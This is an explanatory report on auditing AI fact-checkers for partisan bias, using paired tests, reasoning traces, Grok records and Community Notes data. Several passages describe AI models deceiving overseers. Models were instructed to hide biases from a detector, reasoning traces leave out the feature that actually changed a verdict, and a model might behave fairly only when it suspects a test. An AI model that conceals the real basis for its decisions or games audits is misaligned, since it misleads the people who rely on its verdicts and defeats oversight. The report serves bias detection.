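In one paired test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of each loan application that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the model treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in the trace for the rejected version, but wrote in the trace for the approved version that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

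Most influential features appeared in the traces. On the loan task, 96 of the 99 features that significantly affected QwQ-32B were not classed as unverbalised, nor were 104 of 107 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In hiring, living near the job raised a candidate's chances by 20 points, and location was cited in the traces for every pair in which the two decisions differed.

These figures are less reassuring for partisan bias than they look. Many of the features the pipeline tested, such as income and collateral, are good reasons for a lending decision, so there is no reason for a trace to omit them. A feature also counts as verbalised if the traces cite it in 31% of discordant pairs and not in the other 69%. Even a trace that dismisses the feature as irrelevant counts as citing it. If a fact-checker wrote "the speaker's party doesn't matter" but its verdict changed with the party, the trace would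 be misleading, so an auditor should count such cases separately.

Whether a model cites a feature also depends on the task. English proficiency had an unverbalised effect on loan decisions in three models. In hiring, its effect was much larger, at 21.5 points, but the traces cited it 79% of the time.

To check the method, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases and hide them. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It missed the other six because the model reading the traces wrongly concluded that they cited the feature.

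Arcuschin and colleagues also revisited a 2024 study by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, in which ChatGPT's ordinary answers to a political questionnaire closely resembled its answers when it impersonated a Democrat. They had GPT-3.5-turbo agree or disagree with the questionnaire's statements, with and without a political role. When told to conceal the role, the model's rate of agreement was 23.4 points higher as a Republican and 14.5 points higher as a Democrat than with no role, and its reasoning never mentioned either role.

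They see the smaller shift for Democrats as indirect support for the earlier finding, since a model that already leans Democratic has less room to shift. The evidence is weak, because both roles raised agreement and agreeing is not inherently a left-wing or right-wing answer. The silence in the traces also came from the model following an instruction. The relevant test for a fact-checker changes the speaker's party and keeps the model's role the same.

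### Reading the discordant pairs

In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose the party appears as a reason in the traces for 8 of the 55 discordant pairs. That is 14.5%, well below the 30% threshold, so the bias is largely unverbalised. But some of the 55 verdicts probably changed by chance, and if the party caused only 25 of the changes, the rate could be as high as 32%. The auditor should therefore report the counts as well as whether the rate is above or below the threshold.

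The 47 pairs that don't cite the party are still informative, because they contain two lines of reasoning about the same facts. For the murder claim, the trace for party A might be:

> "Doubled" is a precise claim. The rate rose by half, so the claim is false.

The trace for party B might be:

> The rate rose sharply, and a newspaper did report a doubling. The claim is broadly true.

Neither trace mentions the party, but together they show the model reading the same word strictly for one party and loosely for the other. In a similar example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 found an income of $156,564 suspicious for a janitor described as Caucasian, but called it strong when the same janitor was described as African American.

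To see how common this is, the auditor could hide the party names, shuffle the traces and ask two readers to mark where each pair first diverges. Once the auditor restores the names, the results might look like this invented example.

| First difference between the traces | False only for party A | False only for party B | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter reading of the claim's wording | 21 | 4 | 17 |
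| Reliance on different documents | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Party given as a reason | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| No clear difference before the verdict | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| **Total** | **40** | **15** | **25** |

Strict reading accounts for 17 of the net 25 changes, which suggests that the party affects how literally the model takes a claim. The strict reading might also be a rationalisation for a verdict the model had already reached. The auditor can test this by adding a fixed rule to the prompt, such as accepting any figure within 10% of the true one, and rerunning the pairs. If the net effect falls from 25 to 5, differences in strictness were probably producing most of the bias. If it stays at 25, the model has probably found other ways to justify the same verdicts.

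The readers should also see some pairs in which the verdict stayed the same. If the traces for party A are stricter in those pairs too, the bias affects more claims than the 55 whose verdicts changed.

### When a changed verdict may be fair or accidental

**Changing the speaker can change the claim.** "My party has never voted for a tax rise" is about a different voting record depending on the speaker's party, so the two versions may deserve different verdicts. Claims that name the place, period and quantity avoid this problem.

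The speaker's identity can also be evidence. A model with no other information is right to give more weight to a police chief's murder figures than to an anonymous account's. It might also be reasonable to expect more errors from a party with a poor record on crime claims. But once the model has the police table and the census, it can check the figures without considering the party's record. A test of partisan bias should therefore supply enough evidence to settle each claim.

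**Rewording a test item can change its facts.** In one of the hiring tests that Arcuschin and colleagues rejected, replacing an elite university with a community college also turned a bachelor's degree into a lower qualification. Political wording is harder to check because people disagree about what loaded words imply. All five PolBiX annotators scored as libertarian on a political test, and most as economically left-wing. An auditor would do better to have reviewers with different political views decide, before seeing any verdicts, whether the same evidence would settle both versions.

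**Verdicts can vary between runs.** *When Roles Fail* (2026) runs its fact-checker five times on each political statement and keeps the findings that appear at least twice. In a paired test, the auditor could run each version five times and use the most common verdict. The five runs still count as one verdict in McNemar's test, because they all concern the same claim. Submitting identical versions as a control shows how many verdicts change by chance. These changes rarely make the fact-checker appear to favor one side, but they can hide a small bias.

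Repeating a whole audit can also give different results. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their loan test five times on one model, they found a gender bias every time but an ethnic bias only twice. No two repeats found biases in opposite directions. A single audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

**The model may recognise a test.** A bare claim with a prominent party label looks artificial, and a model that notices might be more careful than usual. The auditor can use real posts, put the party where readers would normally see it, and send the two versions days apart among other requests. If the trace mentions testing, that is a warning sign, but the model may have recognised the test even if the trace doesn't mention it.

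A model that behaved fairly whenever it suspected a test would pass a paired test. The experiment with hidden biases is only partly reassuring on this point. The instructions warned Gemma that a detection system would analyse its responses, and the paired decisions still exposed most of the biases. But the instructions also ordered Gemma to keep applying those biases.

### A combined audit procedure

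An auditor with access to the traces could combine these methods in eight steps:

1. **Record the system.** Save the model version, prompt, search settings and verdict scale.
2. **Plan the tests in advance.** Choose the features, topics and significance threshold before seeing any results. By Arcuschin and colleagues' estimate, if a fifth of pairs are discordant, 1,600 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 3.1-point effect at the 5% level. With a threshold of 0.001, they can detect an effect of 4.6 points.
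3. **Check the pairs.** Ask reviewers with different political views to remove any pair whose versions could deserve different verdicts.
4. **Run the controls and the swaps.** Submit identical versions first, then versions that differ in the chosen feature. Do this with saved documents and again with live search.
5. **Measure the effect.** Report both counts of discordant pairs, the net effect and McNemar's statistic, with a correction for the number of tests.
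6. **Read the traces.** Compare both traces in every discordant pair and in a sample of the others, first with the party names hidden. Then restore the names and count the traces that give the party as a reason, dismiss it as irrelevant or leave it out.
7. **Test the explanation.** Change the suspected cause, such as the rule for approximate figures, and see whether the net effect shrinks.
8. **Repeat after every update.** Run the audit again when the operator changes the model, the prompt or the search tool. Use the old pairs for comparison, and add new ones that the operator has not seen and can't have trained on. Compare the net effects first, since an update may remove mentions of the party from the traces but not the bias.

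Without the original traces, the auditor can still complete the first five steps, and can compare the justifications and tool logs in the sixth.

Further training can change a bias considerably. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of the Qwen 3-8B model and found a gap between intervention and market findings of 9.9 points before instruction tuning and 20.3 points afterwards. Repeating an audit need not be expensive. For 1,000 inputs and 100 features, Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that preparing the pairs costs $80 to $200 and testing each model costs $10 to $350.

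## Records of live verdicts and what they show about bias

Paired tests use claims that an auditor has written or altered. Records of live verdicts show how fact-checkers handled posts that real users doubted, and they cover far more posts than most tests can. But nobody chose those posts to make a fair comparison between the parties, and few have an agreed right answer.

### Requests to Grok and Perplexity

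*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X between February and September 2025. The September 2026 version counts 1,555,275 requests, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a later study of Grok's verdicts. The February version counted 1,671,841.

To measure accuracy, the researchers hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. In the September version, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

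These figures don't show that Grok was as accurate as an expert. A bot can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by giving the most common answer. If three experts rate a post true, true and uncertain, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, but a bot that answers "true" agrees with two of the three experts. The figures also treat all disagreements alike, so a bot saying "true" when an expert says "false" counts the same as one expert saying "uncertain" when another says "false". And the two percentages could be the same even if most of Grok's disagreements hurt one party while the experts' were evenly spread.

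The February version also compared the two bots on the posts that both had rated. They gave the same rating to 52.6% of these posts, and for 13.6% one answered "true" and the other "false". Unless the bots were judging different claims in the same post, at least one of them was wrong whenever they gave opposite answers, so their error rates on the shared posts must add up to at least 13.6%. An auditor can calculate this minimum without knowing which bot was right.

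The API versions of Grok that the researchers tested agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. An auditor who tests only the API may therefore get better verdicts than the public gets.

Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity, so the asker's party probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

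### Three explanations for the gap between the parties

Suppose a fact-checker rates 50% of the queried posts from party A as inaccurate, and 42% of those from party B. The table gives three invented scenarios that would produce those figures. Each cell lists party A's figure first, then party B's.

| | Real difference | Choice of posts | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts among all posts | 25%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
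| False posts among queried posts | 50%, 40% | 50%, 40% | 40%, 40% |
| False posts rated inaccurate | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 95%, 90% |
| True posts rated inaccurate | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 20%, 10% |
| **Queried posts rated inaccurate** | **50%, 42%** | **50%, 42%** | **50%, 42%** |

In the bias column, for example, the fact-checker rates 95% of party A's false posts and 20% of its true posts inaccurate, so it rates 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50% of the party's posts inaccurate overall. An auditor who has only the bottom row can't tell which column is right. More data wouldn't help. With 100,000 verdicts for each party, the margin of error on the gap would be less than half a percentage point, but all three explanations would still fit.

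According to a post on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), researchers found that conservative and pro-Trump users of X were more likely to share low-quality sources. A poor source can carry a true story, so this doesn't show that these users post more false claims, but it does make it unsafe to assume that users on both sides post them at the same rate.

The choice of posts to check is also uneven. Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. This could widen or narrow the gap. If users query only the most outrageous Republican posts, an unusually high share of those queried will be false, but if they query even mildly doubtful ones, the share will be lower. On Community Notes, *Request a Note* (2025) found significant partisan differences between the posts on which users request notes and the posts that receive them.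 Professional fact-checkers such as PolitiFact and Snopes also select unevenly across parties, according to the earlier research reviewed in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds have also rated Republican posts inaccurate more often. This agreement is evidence of a real difference in accuracy, but weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be, because chatbots draw on what fact-checkers publish. A chatbot that copies a fact-checker's verdict also copies any bias in it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) analyses a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation.

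Swapping the speaker's party in controlled pairs removes both innocent explanations. With live posts, an auditor would need independent labels to compare the bot's mistakes on each party's posts instead of its ratings. That takes a large sample. Suppose the 188 posts were split evenly between two parties and half of each party's posts were true, which would give the auditor 47 true posts per party. If the bot wrongly rated about 20% of them inaccurate, the margin of error on the difference between the parties would be about 16 percentage points, so the auditor could easily miss the 10-point difference in the bias column.

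### Testing models against PolitiFact's verdicts

Published fact-checks are a ready source of labels. DeVerna and colleagues used PolitiFact's in their November 2025 study and found that reasoning helped far less than summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which raised macro F1 by 233% on average. The summaries came from a database covering PolitiFact's work from 2007 to October 2024. The search tool's top six results included the article about the claim 98% of the time, so the models were nearly always given PolitiFact's verdict.

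Ordinary web search gave mixed results. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but about 45% of their responses linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. A model can't find such an article when nobody has checked the claim yet, which is often the case when someone tags Grok under a new post. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse with search than without it, and only 14 of its roughly 6,100 responses contained a link.

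DeVerna and colleagues found a leftward lean in the GPT models' citations, measured by the audiences of the cited websites. Each website's score runs from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did. PolitiFact itself scores about −0.3. An outlet can have a mostly Democratic audience without slanting its reporting.

The models in DeVerna and colleagues' study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The GPT 5.1 chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments gave correct verdicts on 80% to 91% of headlines, though they chose from three labels instead of PolitiFact's six. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more non-credible ones on sensitive topics. Full Fact still found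 chatbots repeating misinformation about wars and AI-generated images in a trial that included Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. These tests used different claims and scales, so they can't measure how much models have improved since DeVerna's study.

The claims PolitiFact checks also differ from the ones people ask chatbots about. Wack and Warren cite an analysis in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles rated a claim true or mostly true. In their own sample of posts that users asked Grok about, 51.4% of Grok's true-or-false verdicts were "true". A fact-checker that correctly labels 90% of false claims and 70% of true ones would be right on 88% of claims in PolitiFact's mix, but only 80% in Grok's. A test on published fact-checks can therefore overstate the accuracy of a model that answers "false" too often, unless the score gives each label equal weight, as macro F1 does.

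### How X decides which notes to display

Community Notes provides another large record, because X publishes every note and rating. Contributors rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then separates the note's general appeal from its appeal to one political side. In simplified form:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

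The algorithm estimates all of these from past ratings. X displays a note if its helpfulness score is high enough.

For example, suppose that left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, leaving out the average and the raters' generosity. One note on the murder claim mocks the candidate and gets an average rating of 1.0 from the left and 0.2 from the right, so its helpfulness is 0.6 and its slant is −0.4. Another note gives the police and census figures and gets 0.7 from both sides, so its helpfulness is 0.7 and its slant is 0. If 80% of the raters lean left, the mocking note has the higher average rating, at 0.84 against 0.70, but the algorithm still ranks the second note higher because its helpfulness is greater.

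Most notes never get that far. A note keeps the status "needs more ratings" if too few people rate it, or if its favourable ratings, even dozens of them, come mainly from one side, as Purnell (2026) explains in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the American think tank R Street.

### Why AI and human notes are hard to compare

Two studies that compared AI and human notes had opposing results. Purnell compared 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts with 392,451 human notes, all written between September 2025 and March 2026. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

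| Share of notes that X displayed | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Li and Bakker's AI writer had a timing disadvantage because it could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

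The number of ratings matters because the algorithm pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome that pull. Suppose the pull equals adding ten ratings of zero. If two notes both have an average rating of 0.50, the one with 22 ratings would score 0.50 × 22 ÷ 32 = 0.34, and the one with 51 would score 0.50 × 51 ÷ 61 = 0.42. If X required a score of 0.40, it would display only the second note.

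Li and Bakker tried to remove this effect by recalculating the scores from only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), and a larger share would have qualified for display (2.4% against 1.9%), though the difference in share could be chance.

The AI accounts had an advantage in Purnell's comparison because they submit different kinds of notes from humans. X never displays notes that call a post accurate. These made up 17.6% of human notes, but AI writers can't submit them. Leaving them out raises the human display rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%. X also lets successful AI writers submit more notes. According to Miller and colleagues, whose paper describes X's design, an AI writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Human contributors who write poor notes about obscure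 posts face no such quota.

X's Community Writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes those unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. Many of its failures are thus deleted before raters can formally reject them. Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted and rejected notes together, and an outside auditor should do the same.

AI writers' share of displayed notes has grown quickly. The publication Indicator put it at 11% on average in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026. By June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52% of displayed notes, according to the company's own figures. Human contributors make many different mistakes, but a political bias in that one writer could affect about half the corrections readers see.

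Li and Bakker's ratings suggest such a bias but don't prove it. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored AI notes 0.098 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters scored them 0.095 higher. Right-leaning raters scored them only 0.012 higher. The AI notes may have leaned left, but right-leaning raters may also have objected to accurate notes on posts they agreed with, or distrusted the sources. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for human writers.

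### Approval by both sides is not accuracy

Approval from raters with different viewpoints is some evidence that a note is right. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* cites experiments in which the combined ratings of small, politically balanced crowds were nearly as accurate as professional fact-checkers. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it appeared before AI writers joined the programme.

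But raters may approve of a note for its tone or sources without checking its facts. In both Purnell's and Li and Bakker's data, critical raters were much less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased than human ones. They called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often:

| Reason given by critical raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative or biased (Purnell) | 21.2% | 33.3% |
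| Argumentative or biased (Li and Bakker) | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect (Purnell) | 31.9% | 31.6% |
| Incorrect (Li and Bakker) | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The raters could be mistaken, but these tags don't suggest that the AI notes were more accurate. Their advantage seems to be neutral language and good sourcing. The AI notes also drew more complaints that no note was needed. Li and Bakker found that this often happened when their writer took a joke or an opinion literally.

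Left-leaning and right-leaning raters can also approve of the same mistake. If a note on the murder claim cites the altered police table, both groups may see an official-looking source and rate the note helpful. The Columbia Journalism Review describes another problem, in which a screenshot of a note spread before raters had finished assessing it. The note, apparently written by AI, wrongly disputed a video of a No Kings protest and led to accusations of manipulation against the broadcaster MSNBC.

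A correct note can also go undisplayed because raters on one side reject it. Suppose an AI writer submits 100 correct notes on each party's posts, and 20 of the notes on party A's posts but only 10 of those on party B's get enough approval from both sides to be displayed. Readers will see party A corrected twice as often, although the writer treated the parties equally. An auditor who looked only at displayed notes would blame the writer for a difference that came from the raters.

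The Community Writer adds to this problem because its designers optimised it for approval. They trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful, and other models predict which posts and drafts will succeed. Such a system may learn to avoid claims that the two sides rarely agree on, even when the evidence is clear.

### What Grok and Community Notes leave unchecked

Wack and Warren compared Grok with Community Notes on the same posts. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 in which users tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". After leaving out deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. A language model classified Grok's verdicts as true, false, mixed or declined. When two human coders checked 100 answers, each agreed with the model on at least 95% of those that both had coded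 true or false.

Among posts for which the researchers recovered an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false. It gave a mixed answer for 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. Community Notes contributors, by contrast, wrote no note on 84.4% of the queried posts, and only 3.3% had a displayed note.

| | Posts Grok called true | Posts Grok called false |
|---|---|---|
| No note written | 89.6% | 74.3% |
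| Note displayed that called the post misleading | 1.6% | 7.0% |

Some of the gap comes from X's rule against displaying notes that confirm a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading. The rule kept all of them from appearing, so Community Notes doesn't help readers who wrongly doubt an accurate post.

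Coverage also varied by subject. Among posts about politics and government, 20.2% received a note and 2.7% had one displayed, so about one in seven posts with a note showed a correction. For technology, the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%, or about one in three. Greater disagreement among raters about politics could explain the difference, though politicians' posts may also attract more unnecessary notes.

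Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. The rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, or gave no evidence, so readers of those public replies have little to check.

Grok's verdicts are also not a reliable guide to which posts were true. Wack and Warren used a Perplexity model to judge 600 cases. Where it reached a clear verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than Grok 3's agreement with professionals, partly because this comparison left out uncertain cases and partly because two models can make the same mistake. Of the 171 notes that X displayed on posts Grok had called true, 98 said the central claim was false. In those cases, either Grok or the note was probably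 wrong, but the record doesn't show which.

The two systems also influence each other. X uses requests to Grok as a signal when it selects posts for AI note writers, so if users question one party's posts more often, the writers will see more posts from that party. Human participation may be shrinking. Indicator cites a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who estimated that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all lower in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends.

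### Using live records to decide which traces to read

An operator who keeps the traces behind live verdicts can use the public record to find the ones that most need attention. Posts that users asked about more than once are a good place to start. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok gave 233 posts both a "true" and a "false" verdict. The sample had 23,572 clear verdicts on 19,042 posts, so at most 4,530 posts had more than one, and at least 5% of those had conflicting verdicts. The traces for each conflict, which outsiders usually can't see, might show whether Grok had read different documents or had judged the same documents differently.

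Live records also contain situations a test designer might not think of. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the start of that conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. When another conflict in the Middle East began on 28 February 2026, mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million in a day, from an average of 1.27 million, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A fact-checker that does well on settled claims may do much worse at the start of a conflict, when evidence is thin and demand is high.

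A third use is to watch for changes over time, since an operator may update a model without announcing it. In a standard monthly audit, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. That audit used prompts written for the purpose, whereas with live verdicts the posts change as well as the model. Suppose the share of party A's posts that a fact-checker rates inaccurate rises from 50% to 58% in the month after an update, while party B's stays at 42%. The update may have introduced a bias, or party A's supporters may have spent the month sharing a false story. The operator could find out which by running the previous month's posts through both versions of the model, with the same saved documents.

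The traces from those runs could suggest why the verdicts changed, which the public record can't do. Neither the traces nor the record can establish which verdicts were right. An auditor could hire experts to judge the posts, but the professionals in Renault and colleagues' study agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. Keeping only the posts on which every expert agrees would give more reliable labels, but it would remove the disputed posts, where a small partisan bias is most likely to change the verdict.
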